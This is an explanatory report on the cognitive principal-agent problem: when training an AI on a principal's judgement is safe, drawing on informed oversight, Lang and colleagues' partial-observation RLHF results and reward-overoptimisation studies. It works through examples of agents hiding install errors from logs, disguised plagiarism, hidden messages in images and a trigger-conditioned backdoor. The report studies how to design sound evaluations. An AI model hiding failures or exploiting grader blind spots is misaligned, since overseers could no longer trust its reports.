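# The cognitive principal-agent problem: when an agent is trained to maximise a principal's judgement of its work

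## The setting: work rewarded by the principal's judgement

The cognitive principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates thinking to an agent and rewards the agent according to the principal's judgement of the result. A patient who asks a specialist for advice is a principal, and so is a company that trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers. If the agent notices things that the principal misses, the answer the principal likes most may not be the one that serves the principal best, and an agent that gets better at earning approval may give such answers more often. Anyone who designs such an evaluation therefore needs to know when maximising the principal's approval is safe.

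Few writers use the phrase "cognitive principal-agent problem". Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, came close in a 2019 talk when he spoke of "principal-agent problems related to cognitive work". His example was a funder who pays university researchers to find the best way to treat cancer, while the researchers also want to look impressive and collect citations. Most writing on AI uses other terms, and much of it calls the principal the overseer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "informed oversight" in 2016 for the task of giving the principal enough of the agent's knowledge to judge its output. Taylor (2016) listed it among eight research topics and described it as the problem of training a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Scalable oversight is the wider effort to keep human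 judgement useful on work that people cannot easily check unaided.

Reward hacking is a failure in which the agent obtains a high evaluation by means that do not serve the purpose of the work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) treats it as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested parties produce the result the designer wants. According to the essay, reward hacking has grown worse and more sophisticated as developers scaled up training on automatically checkable tasks. Even an automatic check involves judgement, because whoever wrote it built in their own view of what success looks like. LaCroix (2026) applies the economists' framework more broadly in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what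 cost. The question of "for whom" matters a great deal in practice, but this report covers the narrower problem of what can go wrong even with a single principal whose interests are settled.

### One round of delegation

A compact notation comes from Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a site of explanatory articles about mathematics and AI alignment. With a symbol added for the task, one round runs as follows:

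1. The principal sets a task, x.
2. The agent returns an output, y = A(x).
3. The principal examines the output and gives it a score, the evaluation B(x, y).
4. The agent receives that score as its reward.

The true value U(x, y) is how well the output for the task serves the principal's real interests, whether or not the principal can tell. None of the four steps uses U, so the agent's gains and losses depend only on B.

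Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, which Stuhlmüller adapted from his talk, opens with a client who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert answers no, because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another answers yes, because over ten years the surgery pays for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The client can read both answers and still not know which expert deserves the fee. Ought then assumes that the experts care only about the score they receive. The question is whether the client can arrange the incentives so that such experts help as much as experts who care about the client for their own reasons.

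Real doctors care about other things too, and Stuhlmüller expected that a working solution would eventually have to assume more about the experts than a desire for high scores. He started with only that assumption because it applies to both people and machines. It is also less of an exaggeration for a machine, since training shapes the system according to its score.

With a language model, x is a prompt and y is the text the model produces. People rate the text, or pick the better of two texts. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make higher-reward outputs more likely, which amounts to increasing the average of B(x, A(x)) over the training tasks. Because people are slow and training needs many scores, developers often fit a reward model, a second learned system that predicts the principal's evaluation and replaces it during training. The grader can also be a language model. Redwood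 Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes such graders, which read transcripts and produce scores that inform the reward.

Each substitution adds another way for B to differ from U. The person may misjudge the answer, and the reward model may mispredict the person's judgement. The agent's reward depends on the final score, so an honest and careful rater does not help much if the reward model has learned to give long answers higher scores.

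### What "cognitive" adds

Economists have mostly studied delegation in which the principal cannot watch the agent work. The agent may then serve its own interests, because the principal cannot directly verify its effort or intentions. *AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem* explains this problem, which economists call moral hazard, and applies it to AI. *Equilibrium Contracts and Boundedly Rational Expectations* sets out the textbook model before relaxing one of its assumptions. The model has a production function p(y | a), which gives the probability of each output y given the agent's action a. The contract ties pay to y, and the agent, who knows p, chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

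A shop owner who pays commission is in roughly this position. The owner sees the sales and not the effort behind them. But the owner can count the sales, and sales are what the owner wanted. (How much of the theory applies to AI is a question that *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* takes up directly.)

In cognitive work, the principal may see the whole output but not the thoughts that produced it. The client with the glasses has the entire recommendation, but does not know which study the expert remembered, which complication the expert considered too rare to mention, or why the expert left it out. The principal therefore cannot write U, the quantity that could settle the matter, into a contract, and relies on an opinion instead.

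Ought contrasts open-ended tasks, which are the hard cases, with closed tasks, where anyone can check success. Closed tasks include winning a game of Go, raising a company's revenue, and convincing Bob to buy a book. Open-ended tasks include designing a great board game, raising the value a company creates for society, and finding a book that will help Bob. In open-ended tasks, working out what it means to do well is part of the job. Judging this work by its results is difficult because they can take years to arrive and may be hard to interpret. Stuhlmüller's example is choosing which charitable causes to support, where ten years may pass before anyone sees an outcome. The principal is left to judge the agent's reasoning, which is also difficult because the purpose of delegating was to use someone who knows more.

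A principal that rewards only what it understands gives up actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and with them much of the benefit of a capable agent. Christiano made this point in reply to a commenter who raised that policy as a cautious option beneath his essay on reward engineering (turning a person's preferences into a reward for training). He attributed the gap in knowledge to training, which adjusts the agent's parameters over a huge number of steps. The agent picks up regularities because they help it succeed. The principal can study the same data, but its explicit procedure is not guaranteed to capture everything the agent absorbed.

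### Three relations between the agent and the evaluator's errors

Every real evaluation has errors. The error on a given output is B(x, y) − U(x, y). Whether the agent, or the process that trains it, can exploit this error matters more than its size.

The agent cannot foresee some errors in the principal's judgement. A rater might click the wrong button, or a client might mark an answer down after a bad night's sleep. Nothing about the output would have told the agent whether the score would be too high or too low. If the agent expects such errors to average out, its best plan is still to do good work, though the noise slows learning and makes some fees unfair.

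**Errors the agent can foresee.** Ought's early experiments deliberately created a situation in which an expert could foresee a judge's errors. The experts read a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, and a judge who had not read it had to decide whether the project could have worked. One answer was that the approach had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound plausible to a judge who knows nothing about the project. Stuhlmüller told his audience that the experimenters had asked one expert to be accurate and honest, and the other to trick the judge with an answer that any reader of the article would clearly see was wrong. The dishonest expert knew what the article said and that the judge had not read it, which was enough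 to predict where the judge would go wrong.

Whether an error is foreseeable therefore depends on both the judge and the agent. The same judge would be reliable enough with an expert who had not read the article either. It also depends on how long the agent has worked with that judge. A fixed reward model makes the same mistake whenever the same kind of phrasing comes up, so an error that looks random on one output becomes a pattern over ten thousand. Designers who test an evaluation with an untrained agent and find only noise have learned little about how reliable it will be once the agent is trained.

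**Outputs that act on the evaluator.** Finding Bob a book that will help him is an open-ended task, while convincing him to buy one is closed. If the reward for finding him a helpful book depends on Bob's own verdict, an agent can earn as much by convincing him as by helping him, and convincing him may be much easier. The agent can flatter or frighten its judge, or frame the answer so that its weak points no longer look weak.

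Within a single round, persuading the principal is only another way for B to exceed U. A principal who was merely ignorant can later learn the missing fact and correct the score. One whom the agent has persuaded will sincerely give the same wrong score on a second look. Over many rounds, the evaluation also stops being a fixed function, because each output changes how the principal judges later ones, and the agent can gain from making the principal easier to please. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a related technical problem. It considers an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it, whereas most designs keep the two in separate stages. One pitfall is that such an agent can have reason to steer what it learns towards a reward that is easier to obtain.

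### Exploitation without intent

Some of the literature is about agents that trick and flatter their principals deliberately. *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex until it can plan competently and creatively and understands its own situation well, including that it is a machine-learning model and how its developers trained it. An agent like Alex could engage in intended exploitation, which means working out where its graders go wrong and planning around their mistakes.

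The evaluator's flaws can shape the outputs even when the agent isn't trying to exploit them. In *Best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a model writes n pieces of reasoning, a weak classifier scores each one, and the experimenter checks whether the highest-scoring piece reaches the correct final answer. As n grows, correctness often rises and then falls. The model stays the same, so the fall can't come from it trying harder to fool the classifier. Only the number of candidates changes, and with enough of them, some will score well because of the classifier's mistakes. Reinforcement learning applies a related kind of selection to the agent itself, and the effects last because it makes the habits behind high-scoring outputs more common.

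People can do this to themselves. A commenter on Christiano's essay described someone defending a network using an imperfect attack detector. The person tries many measures, and one happens to make the detector miss an ongoing attack. That measure looks like a success, so the person uses it much more.

In the essay, Christiano placed his main hope in an overseer who is smarter than the agent and can see some of its thinking, and who could therefore notice an attack on the evaluation as it develops and prepare for it. A commenter in the same discussion objected that this does not seem to help when the attack comes from the training process. The agent might be thinking about something unrelated to the overseer, and that line of thought might happen to trigger a flaw in the evaluation. The agent thinks this way only because training has favoured whatever scores well, so its thoughts contain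 no plot for the overseer to find.

Another participant called this a real concern but gave some reasons for optimism. An overseer could inspect successive versions of the model during training, find where an exploit began to develop, and retrain from just before that point. Informed oversight, if it worked, would remove the many attacks that rely on something the agent knows and the overseer does not. The training process is also much dumber than the model, so the most worrying attacks should come from the model. The commenter objected that ruling out one class of attack leaves the others, and that a dumb process with enough computing power could eventually find them all. The participant replied that such a search would at least be slow and continuous, so checks along the way should catch it. The commenter doubted that this would stay true of future training methods.

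The two turned out to have different set-ups in mind. The optimist assumed that the model would learn to answer questions by supervised learning, copying answers supplied to it, and that reinforcement learning would be used only to make the model transparent to its overseer. The commenter was worried about a model whose answers are themselves rewarded according to the overseer's score, the arrangement described in this section, and concluded that the optimist had been addressing an easier problem. The optimist mostly agreed, and was more sceptical than Christiano about leaving supervised learning behind. Christiano's reason for leaving it was that he could not see how a developer who gave up reinforcement learning would keep pace with those who used it, unless it turns out to add nothing.

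## When maximising the judgement is harmless

An evaluation can contain many mistakes and still be safe to maximise, as long as they don't rank a worse output above the best one. For each output y that the agent can produce for a task x, let E[B(x, y)] be the score the agent expects and E[U(x, y)] the true value it expects, given what it knows when it chooses. The evaluation is adequate if the outputs with the highest expected score are also the outputs with the highest expected true value. An agent that cares only about its score then does what a devoted agent would do with the same knowledge.

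Arbital uses a stronger requirement, that B be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to the agent. Roughly, the agent must be unable to predict in which direction the score will be wrong. That is enough for adequacy, but it is more than a designer needs. If a teacher gives every essay 0.2 too much, the mistake is predictable but harmless, because the order of the essays stays the same. But if the teacher adds 0.2 only to essays with long bibliographies, an essay worth 0.5 with a padded bibliography scores 0.7 and beats an honest one worth 0.6.

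The condition uses the agent's expectations because the agent makes the choice, so adequacy can be lost even if the principal does not change. A teacher who cannot recognise an invented reference marks fairly as long as the pupils don't know how to invent one. Once they learn, they can write essays they could not write before, and one of these may score best.

The condition also concerns only the top of the ranking. If the agent finds the highest-scoring output, it does not matter whether the principal confuses the tenth-best with the twentieth. But training seldom finds that output, and an agent that falls short may produce one the principal overrates, so it is better if the principal ranks the lower outputs correctly too. Even unpredictable errors begin to matter when a selection process picks the highest-scoring of many candidates.

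### A principal who knows everything the agent knows

Arbital's entry, last edited in March 2016, refers to two texts by Christiano, one on adequate oversight and one on the informed oversight problem. Christiano begins with a favourable case, in which the principal knows everything the agent knows and possibly much more. If such a principal honestly scores each output by how valuable it expects the output to be, the evaluation is adequate.

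The reason is a rule of probability called the law of iterated expectations. Write K for what the agent knows and K⁺ for what the principal knows, where K⁺ contains all of K. The principal's score is B = E[U | K⁺], its best estimate of the true value. Before the agent hands in its work, its own expectation of that score is

E[B | K] = E[ E[U | K⁺] | K ] = E[U | K].

The agent's best guess of what a better-informed principal will estimate is its own current estimate. If it expected the principal's estimate to be higher, it would already have a reason to raise its own. The agent therefore ranks its options the same way by expected score as by expected true value. This assumes that the agent and principal start from the same beliefs and differ only in the information they have.

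The extra information in K⁺ does no harm. Suppose an analyst must recommend one of two suppliers. As far as he knows, the first is equally likely to be excellent (worth 1) or useless (worth 0), and the second is certain to be mediocre (worth 0.4). His manager already knows whether the first is excellent or useless. The analyst expects a score of 0.5 for recommending the first and 0.4 for the second, so he recommends the first, which is the right choice given what he knows. Half the time he gets a zero, which he may find unfair, but he still has no reason to recommend the second. If the situation comes up often, he also learns from the scores what the manager knows, and his recommendations improve.

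Now suppose the analyst is the one with the extra information. He has learned that the first supplier is about to go bankrupt, but the manager still thinks its chances are even. The manager scores the first supplier 0.5 and the second 0.4, but their true values are 0 and 0.4. The manager reasons as well and scores as honestly as before, yet the analyst gets the higher score by recommending the supplier he knows to be worthless.

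Christiano later gave a version of the argument that compares two outputs directly. If the agent picks output a over output b, it does so because a earns the higher reward. The reward is the principal's expectation of U, so the principal believes that a is better. An observer who trusts the principal's beliefs over both the agent's and their own must also conclude that the agent chose well.

That version sets aside how the agent behaves in situations unlike those in its training. An agent might have learned to behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes. It would earn perfect scores from even the best-informed principal, because the trigger never occurs during scoring. An adequate evaluation gives the agent good incentives for the work that the principal evaluates, but doesn't guarantee anything about its work after the scoring ends.

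### Why a more intelligent principal can still miss things

A principal can be cleverer than the agent and still misjudge its work. Christiano's plagiarism case was meant to show this. A principal asks an agent to write an original piece of literature, and the agent copies from a book, changing enough to disguise the copying. The principal may be a better reader and writer than the agent, but to detect the plagiarism it would have to find the right book among all existing books. The agent doesn't have to search, because it knows which book it used.

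The principal here lacks a single fact that the agent came across while working, the title of the book. More intelligence would help the principal write a better story of its own and might speed up the search through the library, but it would not supply the title. Repeating the agent's task would not supply it either, because a principal writing the same story would follow a different path and might never open that book.

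The cautious policy of rewarding only what the principal understands does not help here either. Christiano objected that actions can't be neatly sorted by whether we understand their consequences, because nearly every action has many consequences we understand and many we don't. The principal also can't rule out consequences it has not thought of. In the plagiarism case, the principal understands every sentence of the story but sees no sign that anything is missing.

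How often would the principal have to catch the copying? The following numbers are made up for illustration. Original work has a true value of 0.6, and the principal scores it correctly at 0.6. A disguised copy has a true value of only 0.1. If the principal misses the copying, the polished prose earns 0.8. If the principal catches it, the score is 0.1. Let q be the probability of detection. The average score for copying is then

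0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.8 − 0.7q.

Original work scores higher on average than copying when 0.6 is greater than 0.8 − 0.7q, that is, when q is greater than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the principal catches one copy in five, copying averages 0.66, but if it catches two in five, the average falls to 0.52, below the 0.6 for original work.

At a detection rate of 30 per cent, copying still earns 0.59 on average for work worth 0.1. The principal is very inaccurate, but its evaluation is adequate because it ranks the two options correctly from the agent's point of view. Even if the agent never works this out, training will make copying more common when it averages 0.66 and less common when it averages 0.52.

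The threshold also depends on how good the agent's honest work is. If its original writing were worth 0.3 and scored 0.3, originality would win only if q exceeded 5/7. A weak writer has more to gain from copying, so a detection rate that is ample for a good agent can be far too low for a poor one. (Scoring a detected copy below its true value would lower the threshold, though penalties have costs of their own.)

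The relevant q is the detection rate for the copies the agent chooses to make, but a designer can easily measure the average over all possible copies instead. That average can be misleading if the agent can tell which copies will go undetected. Suppose the principal recognises every copy from a well-known book and no copy from an obscure one. Tested on an equal mixture, it catches half, which is well above 2/7. But an agent that knows which books are obscure can copy only from those, so q is zero for its copies and their expected score is 0.8.

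### When good work can prove itself

Plagiarism is hard to detect partly because there are so many texts to check against. Arbital has several examples where checking is hard even without a large library. In each, producing an answer is easier than checking it.

In one example, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in only part of the completed grid. The partial grid is valuable if it belongs to some full solution. The principal may be better at Sudoku and can find its own solutions, but most of these won't match the part the agent handed in, so they don't help the principal judge whether that part is valuable.

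A related example uses a one-way function O, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. The principal wants a string y that equals O(111x) for some x, meaning the output of O for an input that begins with three ones. The agent can produce one immediately by choosing x and computing O(111x). The principal sees a string that looks random and has no good way to score it.

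In both examples, an honest agent can prove that its work is good by handing over the rest of the Sudoku grid or revealing x, which the principal can check quickly. An agent with good work has a reason to do this because the proof raises its score. The principal only has to refuse credit to work that comes without proof.

In two further examples, an honest agent has no evidence of its honesty to give the principal. In the first, the principal wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but it can't distinguish a clean picture from one in which the agent has hidden a message, so it has to give every cat picture the same score. A high score rewards hidden messages too, and a low score gives the agent no reason to make clean pictures. In the second, the principal wants a string that does not equal O(111x) for any short x. The intended method is to generate a string at random, but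 if the agent instead picks a short x and computes O(111x), the result looks equally random.

Here a short proof exists only when the work is bad. Someone who knows the hidden message can show how to extract it, and someone who knows x can compute O(111x) and show the match. No comparable proof exists that a picture is clean or a string is truly random. Only the agent that cheated has the proof of bad work, and it would lose its reward by revealing it.

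Christiano's abstract model of cheating has the same structure. It uses an oracle O, a function that anyone can query but nobody can invert. The cheating strategy is to output y = O(zxx), the oracle's answer to an input that contains the same string x twice in a row. The principal sees y and would have to search for an input that produces it, whereas the agent built the input and could expose the cheating with a single query. Plagiarism is similar. Producing the original page proves that a story is a copy, but an honest writer has no short way to show that no such page exists.

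The hidden-message and random-string examples also show that an evaluation can fail even if it never scores bad work above good work. Clean and tampered pictures tie for the top score. An agent that cares only about its score then has no reason to prefer either, so any other influence that favours tampering, even slightly, will decide which it produces. Adequacy therefore has to exclude ties between the best output and a worse one.

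For the random string, the Arbital entry discusses having the principal reward the agent for generating its output in a provably random way, so that the agent could prove its work was good. This works only if randomness is exactly what the principal wants, and the entry expresses doubt that the idea carries over to problems much different from this one. It would not work for essays, for example, because an essay generated at random would be original but not worth reading.

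A commenter beneath the entry drew the distinction between the two kinds of example, and added that realistic tasks usually have many arguments on both sides. The expert who recommends eye surgery will gladly cite the studies in its favour, but may also know of a complication that ought to change the client's mind. The commenter asked how to elicit the negative arguments. One approach is to reward the agent for informative explanations, but an agent that also chooses the action may then choose actions because they give it more to explain.

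The distinction suggests an early check for someone designing an evaluation, which is whether an honest agent could attach something short that would settle whether its work is good. For a mathematical theorem, the agent can often attach a proof. There is usually no equivalent for a program that must contain no concealed weakness, because the principal would have to establish that no weakness is there, while an agent that had hidden one would know exactly where it was.

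### What it would mean to be better informed

If intelligence is the wrong measure, we need another way to define when a principal knows enough. Christiano's attempt in *Towards formalizing universality* shows how demanding this requirement is.

Learning a true fact usually makes a person less accurate about something else. For example, a detective who learns that an innocent man was near the scene of the crime will suspect him more. So if being better informed than someone meant having more accurate beliefs on every subject, nobody could meet that standard.

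Christiano instead defined the idea from the standpoint of an observer. Let E₁ be the principal's expectations, E₂ the agent's and E the observer's. The principal's beliefs dominate the agent's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The left side is what the observer expects X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what it expects the principal's estimate of X to be. If the two are always equal, the observer defers to the principal no matter how much it learns about the agent's opinion. For example, if it learns that the principal estimates a story's value at about 0.3 and the agent estimates it at about 0.9, it expects the value to be about 0.3. The condition fails in the plagiarism case, because an observer that learns that the agent considers the story a copy and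 the principal considers it original would side with the agent.

To apply the definition, we have to say what the agent believes, and asking it is not enough because it might conceal something. Christiano therefore allowed any reasonable way of attributing beliefs. For example, an observer could watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and work out what it must believe about the position. A principal is "universal" in his sense only if it does at least as well as the beliefs that any such method would attribute to the agent. He admitted that "reasonable" was the least formal part of the definition.

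A principal can't satisfy this condition by ignoring methods it does not understand. Suppose the agent is a program found by searching through many simple programs for one that labels images well. It may rely on patterns that no person has described. Its accuracy on the training images is still a good reason to believe it, so a principal who disregards those patterns knows less than the agent does.

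Christiano considered how an idealised team of people, who split hard questions into easier ones, might keep up with such an agent. If the agent reasons from a few axioms, the team can follow the same deductions, see that they predict the training data well, and conclude that the axioms are probably true. This is harder if the agent simulates, atom by atom, a room with a person called Alice in it. The simulation may give the agent a lot of information about what Alice will do, but only in terms of atoms. The team would have to find a hypothesis connecting the atoms to Alice before it could use that information.

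Under this definition, the guarantee depends on the observer. Google's engineers might justifiably believe that a system serves a user well, while the user, who has different beliefs, might reasonably disagree. Selection is also a problem, because an observer may be confident that any given agent won't fool the principal, but a search over many agents could still find one that does. Christiano's answer was to require the principal to be better informed than the whole process, including the search. The search has to be included because the finished agent may not contain the knowledge gained from it in any recognisable form. We would hardly say that a fixed table of responses believes anything, even if training had compressed a long search for the principal's weaknesses into it.

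He called the definition preliminary, and he thought that none of the practical schemes he listed for building such a principal was plausibly good enough without additional mechanisms. The favourable case at the start of his argument is therefore a target, and a designer who assumes that a real principal has reached it is assuming most of what needs to be shown.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

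In the examples so far, the principal at least sees the whole output, but it often doesn't when an AI system browses the web or runs software. For example, a person using a chatbot can give an answer a thumbs up without seeing the pages the chatbot read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens under such conditions when an AI is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings described earlier.

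In their model, the agent knows the full state of its environment, but the evaluator sees only some observations. The evaluator uses these to form a belief about what probably happened, estimates how good that was, and chooses between pairs of runs accordingly. If each state always produces the same observation and there is enough feedback, standard RLHF trains the agent to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator on average.

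On any run, the evaluator may overestimate the true value or underestimate it. The overestimation error is B − U when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error is U − B when that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference way of behaving, which in their main result is the truly best one:

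- Deceptive inflation means that the agent's behaviour leads to more overestimation than the reference does and also looks better to the evaluator.
- Overjustification means that the agent's behaviour leads to less underestimation than the reference does and is also truly worse.

Overjustification is the less familiar idea, because giving the evaluator a more accurate picture doesn't usually seem like a problem. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed but the meeting is less useful.

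Their main theorem is that if the behaviour RLHF favours is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour is not among those RLHF favours, then the favoured behaviour must show at least one of the two failures. The proof uses the fact that on any run, B − U equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The favoured behaviour has a higher average B and a lower average U than the truly best one, so the average difference between its two errors must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation on average, less underestimation, or both.

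In one of their examples, an assistant installs the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that uses the card. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers is worth 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes it. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant could have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation. Let h be the probability that the evaluator then assigns to a hidden failure.

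The evaluator values the silent log at 1 − h(5 + r) and a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever h is less than 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the evaluator has to be more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure before the assistant loses its incentive to hide one. The table gives the average values with r = 1 in two cases, calculated from the formulas of Lang and colleagues. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 0.5. In the second, it installs successfully one time in ten and h is 0.9.

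| What the assistant does after the drivers | Case 1: true value | Case 1: evaluation | Case 2: true value | Case 2: evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the assistant should try the installation openly, but training teaches it to hide errors instead, which is deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. With h at 0.9, the evaluator values the silent log at −4.4, less than a visible failure, so the open attempt scores higher.

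The second case has the same suspicious evaluator, but here the suspicion does harm. CUDA is so unlikely to install that the assistant should stop after the drivers. However, stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator takes for a concealed failure. The assistant is judged better if it makes a hopeless attempt and leaves the errors visible to prove it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification. Whenever the chance of success is below one third but above zero, no level of suspicion makes standard RLHF favour stopping. This is because stopping always leaves the same ambiguous log, while trying and hiding any errors leaves it only after a failure and otherwise shows a success.

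In a second example, no level of trust, even between the extremes, leads the assistant to do what the user wants. The assistant may install NumPy, a mathematics library, and the ordinary command logs only errors, so an empty log could mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant skipped it. If the evaluator readily assumes success, the assistant does best by skipping the installation. If the evaluator doubts it, the assistant does best by producing a long, detailed log that the user does not want. The quiet installation that the user wants is never the assistant's best option, because it produces an empty log only when it succeeds, while skipping always produces one.

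Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator and then computing the best behaviour under each model. The point at which the behaviour switched matched the theory exactly in the CUDA example, and in all but four settings in the NumPy example. The experiments confirm the mathematics in small artificial worlds, but they don't test whether people form beliefs in this way. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real evaluators do not consider every possible state of a complex environment and calculate an average.

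A natural remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator could see and would have believed, so that it can infer what the evaluator wants. In tests on four versions of the two examples, this led to the truly best behaviour in three, while standard RLHF failed in all four. The remedy failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success, so the algorithm can't determine which kind the user prefers and may settle on a reward that favours hiding errors. More feedback of the same sort would not help. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that this kind of ambiguity should have remained there too.

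Partial observation does no harm if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about the environment. The average evaluation then equals the average true value, even if the evaluator sees nothing. For example, an evaluator who knows that the assistant always hides errors will correctly interpret a log that shows none. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it fits Christiano's argument well. The evaluator needs the agent's knowledge of how the output came about, and watching every step is only one way to get it.

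Later experiments studied the question in language models rather than toy worlds. Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024) and Denison and colleagues (2024) as detailed evidence that this kind of deception emerges when evaluators have a partial view or too little time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends this concern to AI agents that do safety research. It argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes will probably not resemble human ones.

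If that is right, a principal's record of judging human work is a poor guide to how well it will judge a trained agent's. An editor who catches 40 per cent of human plagiarists is above the 2/7 threshold in the copying example, but might catch only 20 per cent of a trained agent's copies, in which case the agent does better by copying.

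## How much optimisation an imperfect judgement can bear

Few real evaluations are adequate in the sense just described, but an inadequate one can still be useful. The harm its errors do depends on optimisation pressure, which is how far training or selection pushes outputs towards high scores. The simplest way to apply this pressure is to sample N outputs from an agent and keep the highest-scoring one.

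Suppose each output's true value U is drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its score is B = U + error, where the error is an independent draw from the same distribution. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the highest score among N = 1,000 outputs averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. True value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The highest-scoring output's true value therefore averages about 2.3.

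A principal who trusts the winning score overrates the output by a factor of two. Selection has still helped a lot, because an output picked at random averages 0. A judge who made no errors would have reached 3.24.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When value and error are independent, normal and average zero,

E[U | B] = B × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(error)).

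If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the fraction is one tenth. The highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs then has a score of about 10.3 and an expected true value of about 1.0. Even this judge is worth using, and adding candidates never lowers the expected true value of the selected output.

### When the highest scores are mistakes

The reassuring result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose one output in 1,000, whatever its quality, also triggers a fault in the judge that adds an enormous bonus to its score. The bonuses vary so widely that if several outputs trigger the fault, the one with the largest bonus scores highest, however good or bad it is. The table gives the averages with and without the fault.

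| N | Winning score, ordinary errors | True value, ordinary errors | True value, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With ten candidates, the faulty judge is almost as good as the sound one. With 10,000, the batch almost certainly contains a fault, and the winner is no better than a random output. The best N is about 150. A designer who tested this judge on small batches would have little warning of what happens in large ones.

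The fault is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed a principal who accepts only outputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the accepted outputs falls back to the average for all outputs, because an extreme score nearly always comes from a very large error. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound.

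Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one of them Starling 7B-alpha, to see what kind of error they make. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text that would earn unusually high rewards, but found only small gains from strings that the chat model would almost never write. These results are mildly reassuring about two models from 2024, but the researchers note that the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and that later sources of reward may have heavier tails.

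An evaluation can also be unsafe to optimise hard if the size of its errors depends on the output's true quality, even when those errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge who scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes large errors on middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest scores go to middling outputs, because only their scores can be raised far by error. Stronger selection therefore eventually stops improving expected true value. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the formulas for normal distributions give 1, the top of the middling band.

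### When a high score costs something else

Errors do not have to be freakish to do damage. An agent with limited time can improve the parts of its work that earn a score by neglecting the parts that don't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of this with four main assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that the principal values, and more of any of them is better.
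- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The agent's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The agent keeps improving its objective until it is as high as it can go.

Each ignored attribute has a minimum value. If the process converges, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could raise its objective by lowering that attribute a little further.

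Their main theorem gives the condition under which this is disastrous. The condition is that, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the principal is closed and bounded. If it holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually leaves the principal below any given level of utility. The converse also holds. Loosely, the condition means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when there are diminishing returns.

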